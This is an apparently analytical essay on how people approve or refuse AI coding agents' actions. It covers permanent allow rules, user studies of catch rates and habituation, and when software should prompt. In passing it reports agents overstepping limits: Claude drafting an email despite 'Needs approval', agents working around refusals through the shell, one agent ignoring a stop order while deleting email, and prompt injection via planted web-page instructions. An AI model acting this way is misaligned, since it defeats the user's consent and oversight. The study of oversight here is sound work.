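With passkeys, an attacker on another computer can't make the victim's phone ask her to approve his login, and there is no password to steal. The user's device holds a secret key, and the website stores a matching public key. To log in, the device signs a fresh challenge from the website, usually after the user unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. The signature is tied to the website's address, so a fake page can't use it. Risky Biz News notes that logins based on FIDO, the standard behind passkeys, are not vulnerable to MFA fatigue, and Microsoft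 ranks passkeys among the best safeguards available.

Attackers then look for a way around the login. They can persuade a help desk to register a new device, use an older login method that the company still accepts as a backup, or steal the token that keeps a user logged in. Token theft made up 2.4% of the attacks in Microsoft's 2025 figures, about 700 times the share for attacks on MFA.

People can still be tricked into approving other things. In consent phishing, an attacker asks the user to grant a malicious app access to her account. Microsoft notes that these consent screens look legitimate and seem harmless because they don't ask for a password. The app keeps its access until someone revokes it, even if she resets her password. A stronger login only confirms her identity, so it can't help her judge whether the app should have access. Approving an agent's action requires a judgment much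 closer to this one than to confirming a login.

### What carries over to agents

A person can answer login prompts well by refusing any request she didn't cause. She nearly always knows whether she has just typed her password, so in signal detection terms her sensitivity is very high, even if she knows nothing about computers. If she refuses a legitimate request by mistake, she loses only the few seconds it takes to log in again. Technical faults occasionally cause unexpected requests, and Cisco Talos advises employers to tell staff whom to ask about them, but she can refuse first and ask afterwards.

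No such rule works for agents. The user gave the agent its task, so she expects prompts, and harmful ones arrive in the same window and from the same program as harmless ones. Even a request caused by instructions that an attacker planted in a web page comes from the agent she started.

| | Login prompt | Agent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source of a bad request | Someone else with her password | Her own agent, through a mistake or planted instructions |
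| What she needs to know | Whether she is logging in now | What the action will do and whether her task calls for it |
| Cost of refusing a good request | Logging in again | A stalled task, or a detour by the agent |
| What a repeated request suggests | An attack | Often nothing, since agents repeat ordinary steps |

These differences also affect which remedies would work for agents. Asking the agent's user to copy a number would achieve little, because it would only confirm that she is at the right screen, and she could copy it correctly while approving a harmful command. A closer equivalent would ask her for something that she knows and the agent may have got wrong. Before a payment, for example, she could type the amount and recipient she intends without seeing the agent's version, and the software could compare the two. This would catch a payment altered by an attacker, but only if she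 had settled those details beforehand. It would not help the programmer decide whether to delete a cache she had never thought about.

Information about what led to a request is more useful than location details. An agent's software could show that the command followed a visit to an unfamiliar web page, much as the ledger tested by Hossain and colleagues traced an attachment back to raw invoice rows. The user would still have to read and judge this information, as the employee in Lyon does.

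Refusals also protect less than they seem to if the agent can ask again. A refusal usually reaches the model as text, and the model then looks for another way to finish the task. Without any bad intention, it may repeat the command, split it into two, or use the shell to open a file that the user has just kept from its file-reading tool. Suppose a user refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and her answers are independent. If she sees the request five times, the chance that she approves it at least once is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Independence is a simplification, since she may remember her first refusal or lose patience, but a catch rate measured on single requests is too optimistic for an agent that persists.

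A limit on repeated requests is harder to design for coding agents than for logins. A person rarely logs in twenty times in ten minutes, but an agent may have good reasons to run the same tests twenty times. It would make more sense to count refusals and remind the user when a new request would do something she has already refused. This is easy when the command is identical, but if the agent has reworded it, the software often can't reliably recognize that both versions would have the same effect.

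By his own account, the Uber attacker used a WhatsApp message to suggest that approving the login would stop the interruptions. In coding agents such as Claude Code, the prompt itself can include a button that allows the command from now on. The deny button applies only to the current request, so a user who wants the interruptions to stop has a reason to choose permanent approval.

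## Permissions that outlast the click

Permanent approval reduces approval fatigue by removing later prompts. But the user judges only the command in front of her, and her approval also covers commands the agent hasn't produced yet.

### How one answer comes to cover many

When a user approves an action for future use, the software has to decide which later requests the approval covers. In Claude Code, a rule can name a whole command or only its beginning. If the programmer allows `python3 clean.py`, the agent can run that script again, even after the script has changed. If she allows every command that begins with `python`, the agent can run any program, since Python also accepts a program typed directly into the command. Such a command can delete `../cache` despite a rule that forbids `rm`, because the command doesn't begin with `rm`.

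Other permissions are tied to a session. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. They found no way within the Cowork app for a user to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once she had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had it when she went back to it. To revoke it permanently, she had to use the operating system's controls, if it had any, or uninstall the app.

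Settings can also allow more than their names suggest. In the Claude chatbot, users could set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Even with "Needs approval" on, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any of them in advance.

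Academic designs are often worse at letting people change their minds. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others adjust their rules based on what users allow or deny during a task, and users can't prevent or undo the adjustment.

### What Claude Code users had allowed

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. The wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. On the first reading, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed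 almost anything; on the second, about a quarter of all active users did.

The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its prompts switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August, so they describe habits before that change. Under automated review, Claude Code ignores allow rules as broad as the Python one, but the rules stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as she switches to another mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts ran on an isolated machine, where a mistake would do little damage, so the figures show how much people had permitted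 but not how much they had put at risk. Auto-approval did contribute to many of the reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, so some of the risk is real.

There is a good argument for these rules. If the programmer already approves every shell command unread, her prompts catch nothing, so a rule that allows every command removes no protection and saves her the clicks. By Herley's reasoning, she may even be right not to read the prompts.

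But the argument holds only if she would have approved the next thousand commands unread as well. Even a careless user may hesitate if the agent asks to run something strange just after opening an unfamiliar web page, and a rule removes the chance to do so. A mistaken rule also does more damage than a single mistaken answer, because it applies to every later command it covers. Creating a rule takes no more effort than approving one command, though it deserves far more thought.

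### Rules written before the agent starts

People might set better limits if they set them calmly in advance, in everyday terms such as spending and deleting. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions on an imaginary day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The tasks called for 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's bank transactions.

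One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. The third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The software applied these rules and let 5 actions that fit none of the categories run without a prompt.

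| | Per-action consent | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action consent (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but including the time spent writing them, they saved only about 13 seconds over per-action consent, and the true saving could easily be zero. The saving would probably grow in a longer trial, because people write the rules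 only once.

The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. They approved 133 of those prompts, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

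Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything the user needed. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. In the other three categories, "never" would have blocked useful actions too, and it did block 11 needed actions.

The higher approval rate at the prompt among people with rules is harder to explain. They saw an overreach prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that category, so the strictest people may have chosen "never" and seen no prompt, which could raise the approval rate on the remaining prompts. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because the overall figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had told the agent to check with them took the prompt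 as a sign that their safeguard was working, but the study can't show this.

A user may still want an action that the task didn't call for, once the agent suggests it. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people whose rules produced a prompt for it. For the other six such actions, people approved 32% of prompts under per-action consent and 61% under their own rules. People also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked which kinds of action the assistant should never take. In the group with rules, 56 such actions came up as prompts, and people approved 24.

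Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller. These late recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and may have differed from the others, which weakens the comparison. When Yan left them out, the gap between rules and per-action consent grew to 25 points, so late recruitment doesn't explain the result. But that estimate rests on only 16 people with rules, and its interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

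Participants also knew that no real money or mail was at stake, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. The four categories were coarse, and people might have chosen "ask" less often if they could have set a spending limit or named a recipient. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the study compares them as whole systems and doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

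### Asking only the first time

Phones have used lasting permissions for longer than AI agents have. An iPhone or a recent Android phone asks for permission the first time an app requests a type of data, such as location, and applies the owner's answer to the app's later requests.

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) examined what a lasting permission would cover. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded every request for protected data, and apps requested the most sensitive kinds 213 times an hour per person. No one could answer that many prompts, so some answers have to cover more than one request.

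But later requests may come in quite different circumstances from the first. Three-quarters of the requests the phones recorded came when the owner had no sign that the app was running. The researchers showed people screenshots of what they had been doing when an app asked for sensitive data, and people said they would have blocked 35% of those requests overall, 29% when the app was visible and 43% when it was running unseen. Someone who lets a map app use her location to guide her home hasn't obviously agreed to let it track her the next morning while she plays a game.

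The same group, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, then measured how often people's first answers differ from their later ones. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), 131 people used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone described a request that an app had just made and asked whether the owner would have allowed it. People said no to 60% of 4,224 requests. The researchers then treated each person's first answer about an app and a kind of data as binding and compared it with that person's later answers. For the typical person, the first answer matched about 85% of the later ones.

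This average combines two kinds of people. About half, called Defaulters, denied either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests, and their first answer was right 93% of the time. The others, called Contextuals, decided case by case, and whether they could see the app affected their answers. Their first answer was right only 64% of the time, so remembering it works worst for the people who weigh each request.

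The circumstances of an agent's requests change in the same way. A user may let an agent read her email to find a flight confirmation, and the agent may later search the same mailbox for details to fill in a form. If the permission is limited only by mailbox, her original approval covers both searches.

### Predicting the next answer

Software could learn which circumstances matter to each person. In the 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone would allow a request, based on the kind of data requested, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on screen, and how often the person had denied similar requests. The model started with what it had learned from other people and adjusted to each new user based on their first answers. After 12 prompts, it predicted people's answers with 96.8% accuracy, and its error rate was about a quarter of the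 rate from simply reusing their first answers.

The model helped Contextuals less, cutting their errors by a little over 40% but still getting about one decision in five wrong. For 10 of the 131 people, the model had low confidence in some predictions, and its typical accuracy was only 60%. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people were answering at random or had reasons that the model's data didn't capture.

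Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people recruited online to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share some of their data with a tool, for example to book travel or file taxes. The possible answers were yes always, yes this time, no this time and never. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones, their self-description and the answers of similar people.

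The model was right 85.1% of the time, but Wu and colleagues counted only the "always" and "never" answers. More than half of all answers applied only once, so the score leaves out most of the cases in which people weren't ready to commit themselves. Software that shared everything would have scored 69%, because that was the share of "always" among the answers counted. The model scored 66.9% without any of the person's past answers and 77.7% with answers to one to four earlier questions, so it did learn from people's own choices. Where people had said "never", it would still have shared their data 15.2% of the time.

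When the model decided only the requests it was confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only about a quarter of all requests. The user would have had to answer the rest.

The answers were also imperfect guides. All but 3% of participants at least once shared data that the tool didn't need. When people wrongly thought a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. The model scores higher when it matches people's answers, including mistaken ones.

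### What a reflexive yes teaches

All these methods treat an approval as evidence of what the user wants. If she approved without looking, her approval is mostly evidence of how she behaves when prompts interrupt her.

Suppose that, on reflection, she would refuse a share *q* of some kind of request, but she only considers a share *a* of them and approves the rest by reflex. Her log would then show:

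approval rate = 1 − *aq*

The log reveals the product of the two numbers, but neither number on its own. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Very different people could produce that rate:

| Share of requests she considers | Share she would refuse on reflection | Approval rate in her log |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 97% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 97% |
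| 5% | 60% | 97% |

Software that learned to approve everything would match 97% of each person's answers. But it would go against what the person would have wanted 3% of the time for the first person and 60% of the time for the last. Its measured accuracy would be the same for both, because it is trained and tested on the same person's answers. This calculation is simplified, since people probably look harder at alarming requests. That would make some refusals more visible in the log, but the log still wouldn't show which approvals were considered.

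A model can also score well by predicting answers that users give out of habit. In the 2017 study, predictions for Defaulters were nearly perfect after six prompts. Some Defaulters may have had firm views, while others may have pressed the same button without thinking. Most denied requests, which was easy because a denial had no effect on the phone. The researchers expected many to become more selective if denials broke their apps. Denying an agent's request stops its work, so users who answer by reflex will usually approve.

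The phone and agent studies both probably collected more careful answers than a working agent would. Wijesekera and colleagues asked people roughly one question a day, and still warned that repeated prompts could habituate them and make their answers less reliable as training data. Wu and colleagues first asked people about their privacy concerns, then warned them with each question that the assistant might request data it didn't need. A coding agent asks far more often, without first asking about privacy concerns or including such a warning.

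Once a model handles permission requests for a user, its mistakes become hard to find. She no longer sees the requests it predicts she would approve, so she can't refuse one and correct the model. Wijesekera and colleagues propose a screen where users can review and change the model's decisions. This would help a user who visits it, but people who don't read prompts may not review past decisions either.

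Systems that learn from users' answers could instead give refusals more weight than approvals. People who approve by reflex rarely refuse by reflex, so one refusal is better evidence of what they want than many approvals. A system could tighten its rules after one refusal but loosen them only after stronger evidence than a series of quick approvals. It could also ignore answers that came too fast for the user to have read the request, although a quick answer to a familiar command may be well considered.

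Yan suggests that the software should propose a rule and let the user confirm it. After she has approved several messages to the same person, for example, it could offer to allow all messages to him and keep asking about new recipients. This question would come up rarely and could look different from an ordinary prompt. She might approve it by reflex too, but allowing messages to one person she already writes to is less risky than allowing every Python command, which could do almost anything on her computer.

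## How well people catch harmful agent actions

Software that learns from users' approvals relies on users to refuse harmful requests, but published approval rates don't show whether they do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from earlier in 2026, reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, so users were refusing less often, unless the company counted differently the second time.

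### What the approval rate leaves open

Anthropic thinks an approval rate that high means many users click through by reflex. By contrast, it notes, users of the same product reject 39% of the written plans in which Claude Code outlines the work it proposes to do.

The contrast does show that users are willing to refuse Claude. But a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach, and rejecting it wastes little because the work hasn't started. Users rarely have anything to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests. So they might read plans and commands with the same care and still reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

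The approval rate also can't show how well people catch harmful requests. When such requests are rare, people who catch all of them approve nearly the same share of requests as people who catch none.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. People who approve everything often turn the prompts off or write broad rules, which removes their approvals from the count. The remaining prompts should be less routine and go to more cautious users, so the rate ought to have fallen. It may have risen because users became less attentive, because newer models made fewer requests that deserved a refusal, or both.

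### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To measure how often people catch harmful agent actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

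Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 17% of testers who met the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

About five in six testers approved a dangerous command before a long session could have worn them down. The later drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can explain at most those 12 points. The other misses may come from habits the testers already had, such as those formed by using agents every day, or from the study itself.

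The drop also compares different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If the timing was random, the earlier prompts probably caused the lower catch rate, though not necessarily through habituation. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the faster ones, and they may have read less from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group, but the overall rate is closer to 17% than to 5%, which suggests that most testers saw the command before their fiftieth prompt.

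### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made automated review the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in people doing badly. It also chose the commands and decided what counted as clearly dangerous. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions, but he had no trouble believing the result about people. He wrote that asking them to click "OK" every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". His agreement comes from experience with such tools and doesn't replace a second experiment.

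The artificial setting probably made the testers more willing to approve. They had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Programmers say they think this way in ordinary work too. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command for that reason was sensibly judging the risk in the test environment rather than whether the command would be harmful in real use. However, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would have raised the catch rate.

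The experiment changed only the prompt's text, which may also have affected the result. The agent's own account of its work presumably still described the harmless step it was about to take, so testers who followed that account and ignored the prompt had no reason to suspect anything. An agent misled by an attacker may also describe its work in harmless terms, so this isn't a flaw in the experiment. But the experiment tested whether people read the command itself, and people can supervise an agent in other ways.

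The most important omission is the share of safe commands that the testers refused. Without it, a catch rate of 13.6% is compatible with very different abilities to tell safe commands from dangerous ones. Using the signal detection model described earlier, each possible rate of needless refusals implies a different sensitivity:

| Safe commands refused | Implied sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 |
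| 3% | 0.8 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 |

If the testers refused 13.6% of safe commands too, they were refusing at random. If they refused one safe command in 200, they could tell safe commands from harmful ones about as well as the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, but were much more reluctant to refuse. Those volunteers had a *d′*, a measure of this ability, between 1.3 and 1.8 depending on the interface.

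The model also assumes that all testers behaved alike, but they may not have. If one tester in seven read every prompt and judged it perfectly while the other six approved everything without reading, the group would catch about 14% of dangerous commands and refuse no safe ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the published result can't distinguish such a group from one in which everyone reads a little, though the two would need different remedies.

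Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Among the flagged sessions that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of at least grade 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Deleting rows from a company's live database would be grade 7. So people do let serious harm through when their own work is at stake. But the figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions, because it leaves out the harmful requests they refused. Flagged sessions are also far from typical, and a standing rule may have let some of the actions run without a prompt.

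### Comparing catch rates across studies

Two smaller studies found people refusing far more. The table sets their results beside Anthropic's, using the same measures:

| Study and interface | People | Share of requests that were harmful | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | 1,053 | One planted command per session | 13.6% | Not published |
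| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 20 | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, per-action consent | 34 | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |

Yan and Anthropic counted different things as harmful. Yan counted overreach, including an airport call that nearly everyone approved. Yan's participants still blocked these actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers blocked the harmful actions they saw, although one would expect overreach to get through more easily than a clearly dangerous command.

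An obvious explanation is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Someone who has just seen three harmful requests is more likely to expect another than someone who has seen 40 harmless ones in a row. People who search luggage or mammograms miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the same may be true of people reviewing approval prompts. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied the share of harmful requests while keeping everything else the same. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that professional reviewers who rarely meet violations may behave differently from their volunteers, and recommend that future studies vary the rate of violations.

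The unpublished rate of needless refusals would help to test the inference. Suppose that rarity made people demand more evidence before refusing but left their ability to judge unchanged. Their threshold for refusing would have to rise by about one standard deviation to lower the catch rate from the 45% that Hossain and colleagues found with short descriptions to 13.6%. Needless refusals would then fall from 8.3% to about 0.9%. If people instead judged as the volunteers did but read only 30% of the prompts and approved the rest, their catch rate would also be about 13.6%, but they would refuse 2.5% of harmless requests. A rate near 1% would therefore be evidence for a raised threshold, and one near 2.5% would be evidence for unread prompts. Neither would be decisive, because the two groups did different tasks and may have differed in skill.

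The studies also differed in people's main task. In the two smaller ones, people only judged requests, making 12 or 18 decisions. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work, and each prompt interrupted them. Busy people can overlook harm even when it isn't rare. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of people working on a task with a compromised agent noticed a problem after a general notice at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them. These percentages measure noticing, not refusing, so they don't belong in the table, but they weaken the case that the base rate explains the whole gap.

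Anthropic's result is probably the better guide to everyday use of agents, where most users are trying to get something done and harmful requests are rare. Anthropic's engineers could gather only 52 real examples of Claude overstepping a user's wishes, because the model has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to record it. Some came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of these requests. The smaller studies are better evidence of what people can do when reviewing is their only task.

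### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Neither the planted-command test nor the smaller studies followed anyone for longer than a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses public records of code review over about seven months. When a coding agent finishes work on a shared project, it can submit the changes as a pull request, and a reviewer then approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. This differs from approving each action, because the work is already done and the reviewer can read the whole change and run tests before answering. But the records follow the same people as they judge more and more work by agents.

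Yu and colleagues studied the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, covering 11,429 reviews in total. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenths, the share of approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for the rest.

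Reviewers also made fewer comments on particular lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and those who became more approving tended to comment less. Yet the typical time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that requests spent longer in a queue and got less active inspection, although the records only contain when each request and review arrived.

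Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern best. They say they can't rule out the rival explanation that the agents got better, because they had no direct measure of quality over time. All four of the main agents in the data received updates in 2025, and a careful reviewer would approve more of their code if it improved.

They offer several arguments against it, which are weaker than they first appear:

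- Reviewers who wrote fewer comments may have been reading less. But good code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, so falling comments and rising approvals would go together under either explanation.
- Approval of code by human authors in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose. This is good evidence against a general slide into leniency. It is no evidence against better agents, since the human authors hadn't received an update.
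- In models fitted to each reviewer separately, approval followed the number of reviews the person had done and hardly followed the date. If better agents were responsible, the date should matter more. But the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, and experience and date rise together, so the models have little to go on. People may also learn to give an agent tasks it can do well.
- The typical size of the pull requests stayed flat, so the later ones weren't simply shorter. A pull request of the same length can still contain fewer mistakes.

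The rise was clear for only one agent, GitHub Copilot, which had 241 reviewers. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the estimates were consistent with no change. Among people who had reviewed several agents, the increases were similar for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But this comparison covered few people, and all three agents may have improved in the same months.

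The study shows that people approved more of the agents' code as they reviewed more of it, but not whether they were right to. Nobody knows which of the 11,429 reviews were of pull requests that should have been rejected, and Claude Code's 97% has the same limitation. Researchers could find out by planting defects, or by tracing later bugs back to the changes that caused them and checking whether reviewers approved such changes more often as they gained experience.

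### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues asked people about their habits directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several statements:

| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
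| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file they name | 31.8% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

A catch rate of 13.6% is hard to explain if nearly half of Claude Code's users read requests carefully, unless careful reading often fails to reveal the danger. More likely, some respondents described how they would like to behave rather than how they do. The sample may also be unusual, because people who volunteer for a survey on permissions probably care about them more than most, and these questions left out anyone who said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* treats the share who admit to becoming less careful as a probable underestimate, which seems right.

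In the interviews, practitioners described how the carelessness develops. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that reading every request would defeat the purpose of a fast assistant, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third reviewed the requests properly and found it exhausting.

People also said that they ration their attention. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected requests. In principle, this is a good strategy, because a user who quickly approves file listings but stops at deletions would have a very high approval rate and still catch a decent share of harmful actions. Anthropic's result suggests that it often fails in practice, since most testers didn't stop even at a clearly dangerous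 command. The strategy requires a person to recognize a risky request from its shape or first few words, before she has read it. Once her answers become automatic, she may approve the request before she recognizes the risk.

The strategy also fails when the request looks ordinary. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. Another asked an agent to change a single project and found that it had also changed others in the same workspace, which its permission covered. Reading more carefully might not have helped either of them, because the problem was what the agent did with the permission.

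Refusals didn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee debugging with Codex refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. He couldn't tell whether it had respected the limits he was trying to set. This may have been normal behaviour, since agents are often supposed to find another way after a refusal. But a study that counts his refusals as catches might overstate how well they protected him.

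### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may supervise their agents in a way that approval counts don't measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops.

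Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not necessarily a loss of oversight. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the figures, because the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience but only reaches about one turn in ten.

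Some of the change may reflect which users stayed. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent, and quicker to correct it, from their first week. Claude Code also started everyone with manual approval at the time, and some people may have taken a while to find the setting they had always wanted.

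A rising rate of interruptions is weak evidence that people catch harmful actions, because most interruptions look like ordinary management of the work. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the largest group, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but stopping one isn't among the common reasons that Anthropic lists.

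An interruption also comes after the agent has begun to act. If the user is watching, it can stop harm that builds up slowly, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a project file by file, but it can't recall a message already sent. The agent may also ignore the interruption, as Summer Yue's did when she ordered it to stop deleting her email.

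## Which actions should reach the person

Users often interrupt an agent too late, and a user who is prompted before every action soon stops reading the prompts. The software around the agent therefore has to choose which actions to ask her about. Each prompt takes time to read and leaves her less attention for the others.

### A rule for asking

The software should ask about an action if:

*b* × *c* × *H* > *r* + Δ*c* × *E*

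The left side, as in the condition for reading, is the chance that the action is harmful, times the chance that she refuses it if it is, times the harm. On the right, *r* is the loss from interrupting her, *E* is the expected harm in all the other prompts she gets, and Δ*c* is how much one more prompt lowers her catch rate for them.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day that might need approval. The software can prompt the user about all of them, or only about the ten that look most dangerous.

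| | Ask about all 200 | Ask about the riskiest 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all harm that the prompts contain | 100% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 14% | 50% |
| Share of all harm stopped | 14% | 45% |

Showing the person ten prompts stops about three times as much harm as showing them 200. The sorting doesn't have to be very good, because at a catch rate of 50%, the short list stops more harm as long as it contains more than 28% of the total.

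The catch rates matter more. The 14% is close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught a planted command, but the 50% is an assumption. Those testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A user who did no better than that with ten prompts would stop about 15% of the harm, so the short list would save her time but protect her hardly any better.

She could do better than that, because sorting also raises the share of harmful requests among those she sees. If one request in 2,000 is harmful and the ten prompts contain 90% of the harmful ones, about one prompt in 110 is harmful. The ideal reviewer described earlier, who has a sensitivity of 2 and treats a harm as a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal, would catch 83% of the harmful requests she sees, compared with 31% without sorting. She would refuse one or two harmless requests a day in either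 case. Real users probably fall somewhere between this ideal reviewer and the testers.

The attention term can be as large as the reading cost. Suppose the agent's actions would do 200 dollars of harm on an average day, 180 of it from the actions in the ten prompts, and that her catch rate falls linearly as the number of prompts rises from ten to 200. An eleventh prompt, about a routine action, would cover about 11 cents of expected harm, and she would stop half of it. Reading it would cost her 33 cents, at the earlier rate of 20 seconds per prompt, and her lower catch rate would let through another 34 cents of harm in the other prompts.

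A large possible harm isn't enough reason to ask. If a command runs a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show, *c* is close to zero and asking achieves little. The software should then block the command, contain it, or show her what the script does.

No product can measure all these quantities, but several methods act on one or more of them:

| Method | Effect on the rule | What still reaches the person |
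|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Lowers *H* for everything inside it | Requests to go outside |
| Risk tiers | Select actions with a high *b* × *H* | Actions that are hard to undo or affect other people |
| Plan approval | Replaces many prompts with one | The plan, before work starts |
| Checks inside a task | Space the prompts out | The work so far, at chosen points |
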